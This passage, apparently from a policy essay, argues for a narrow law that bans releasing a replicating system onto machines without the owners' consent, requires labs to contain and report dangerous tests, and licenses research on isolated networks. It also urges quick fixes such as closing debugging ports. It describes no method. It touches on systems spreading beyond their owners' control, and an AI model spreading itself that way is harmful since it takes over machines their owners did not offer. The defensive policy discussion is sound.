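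A narrower law would avoid most of that conflict. It could forbid releasing a replicating system onto machines without their owners' consent, require laboratories to contain and report dangerous tests, and license research on isolated networks like Toronto's. Controls on publishing the strongest models would remain contentious because they also restrict honest users. The security work doesn't have to wait for agreement on those controls, since a manufacturer can close a debugging port this month, while an international treaty may take years.
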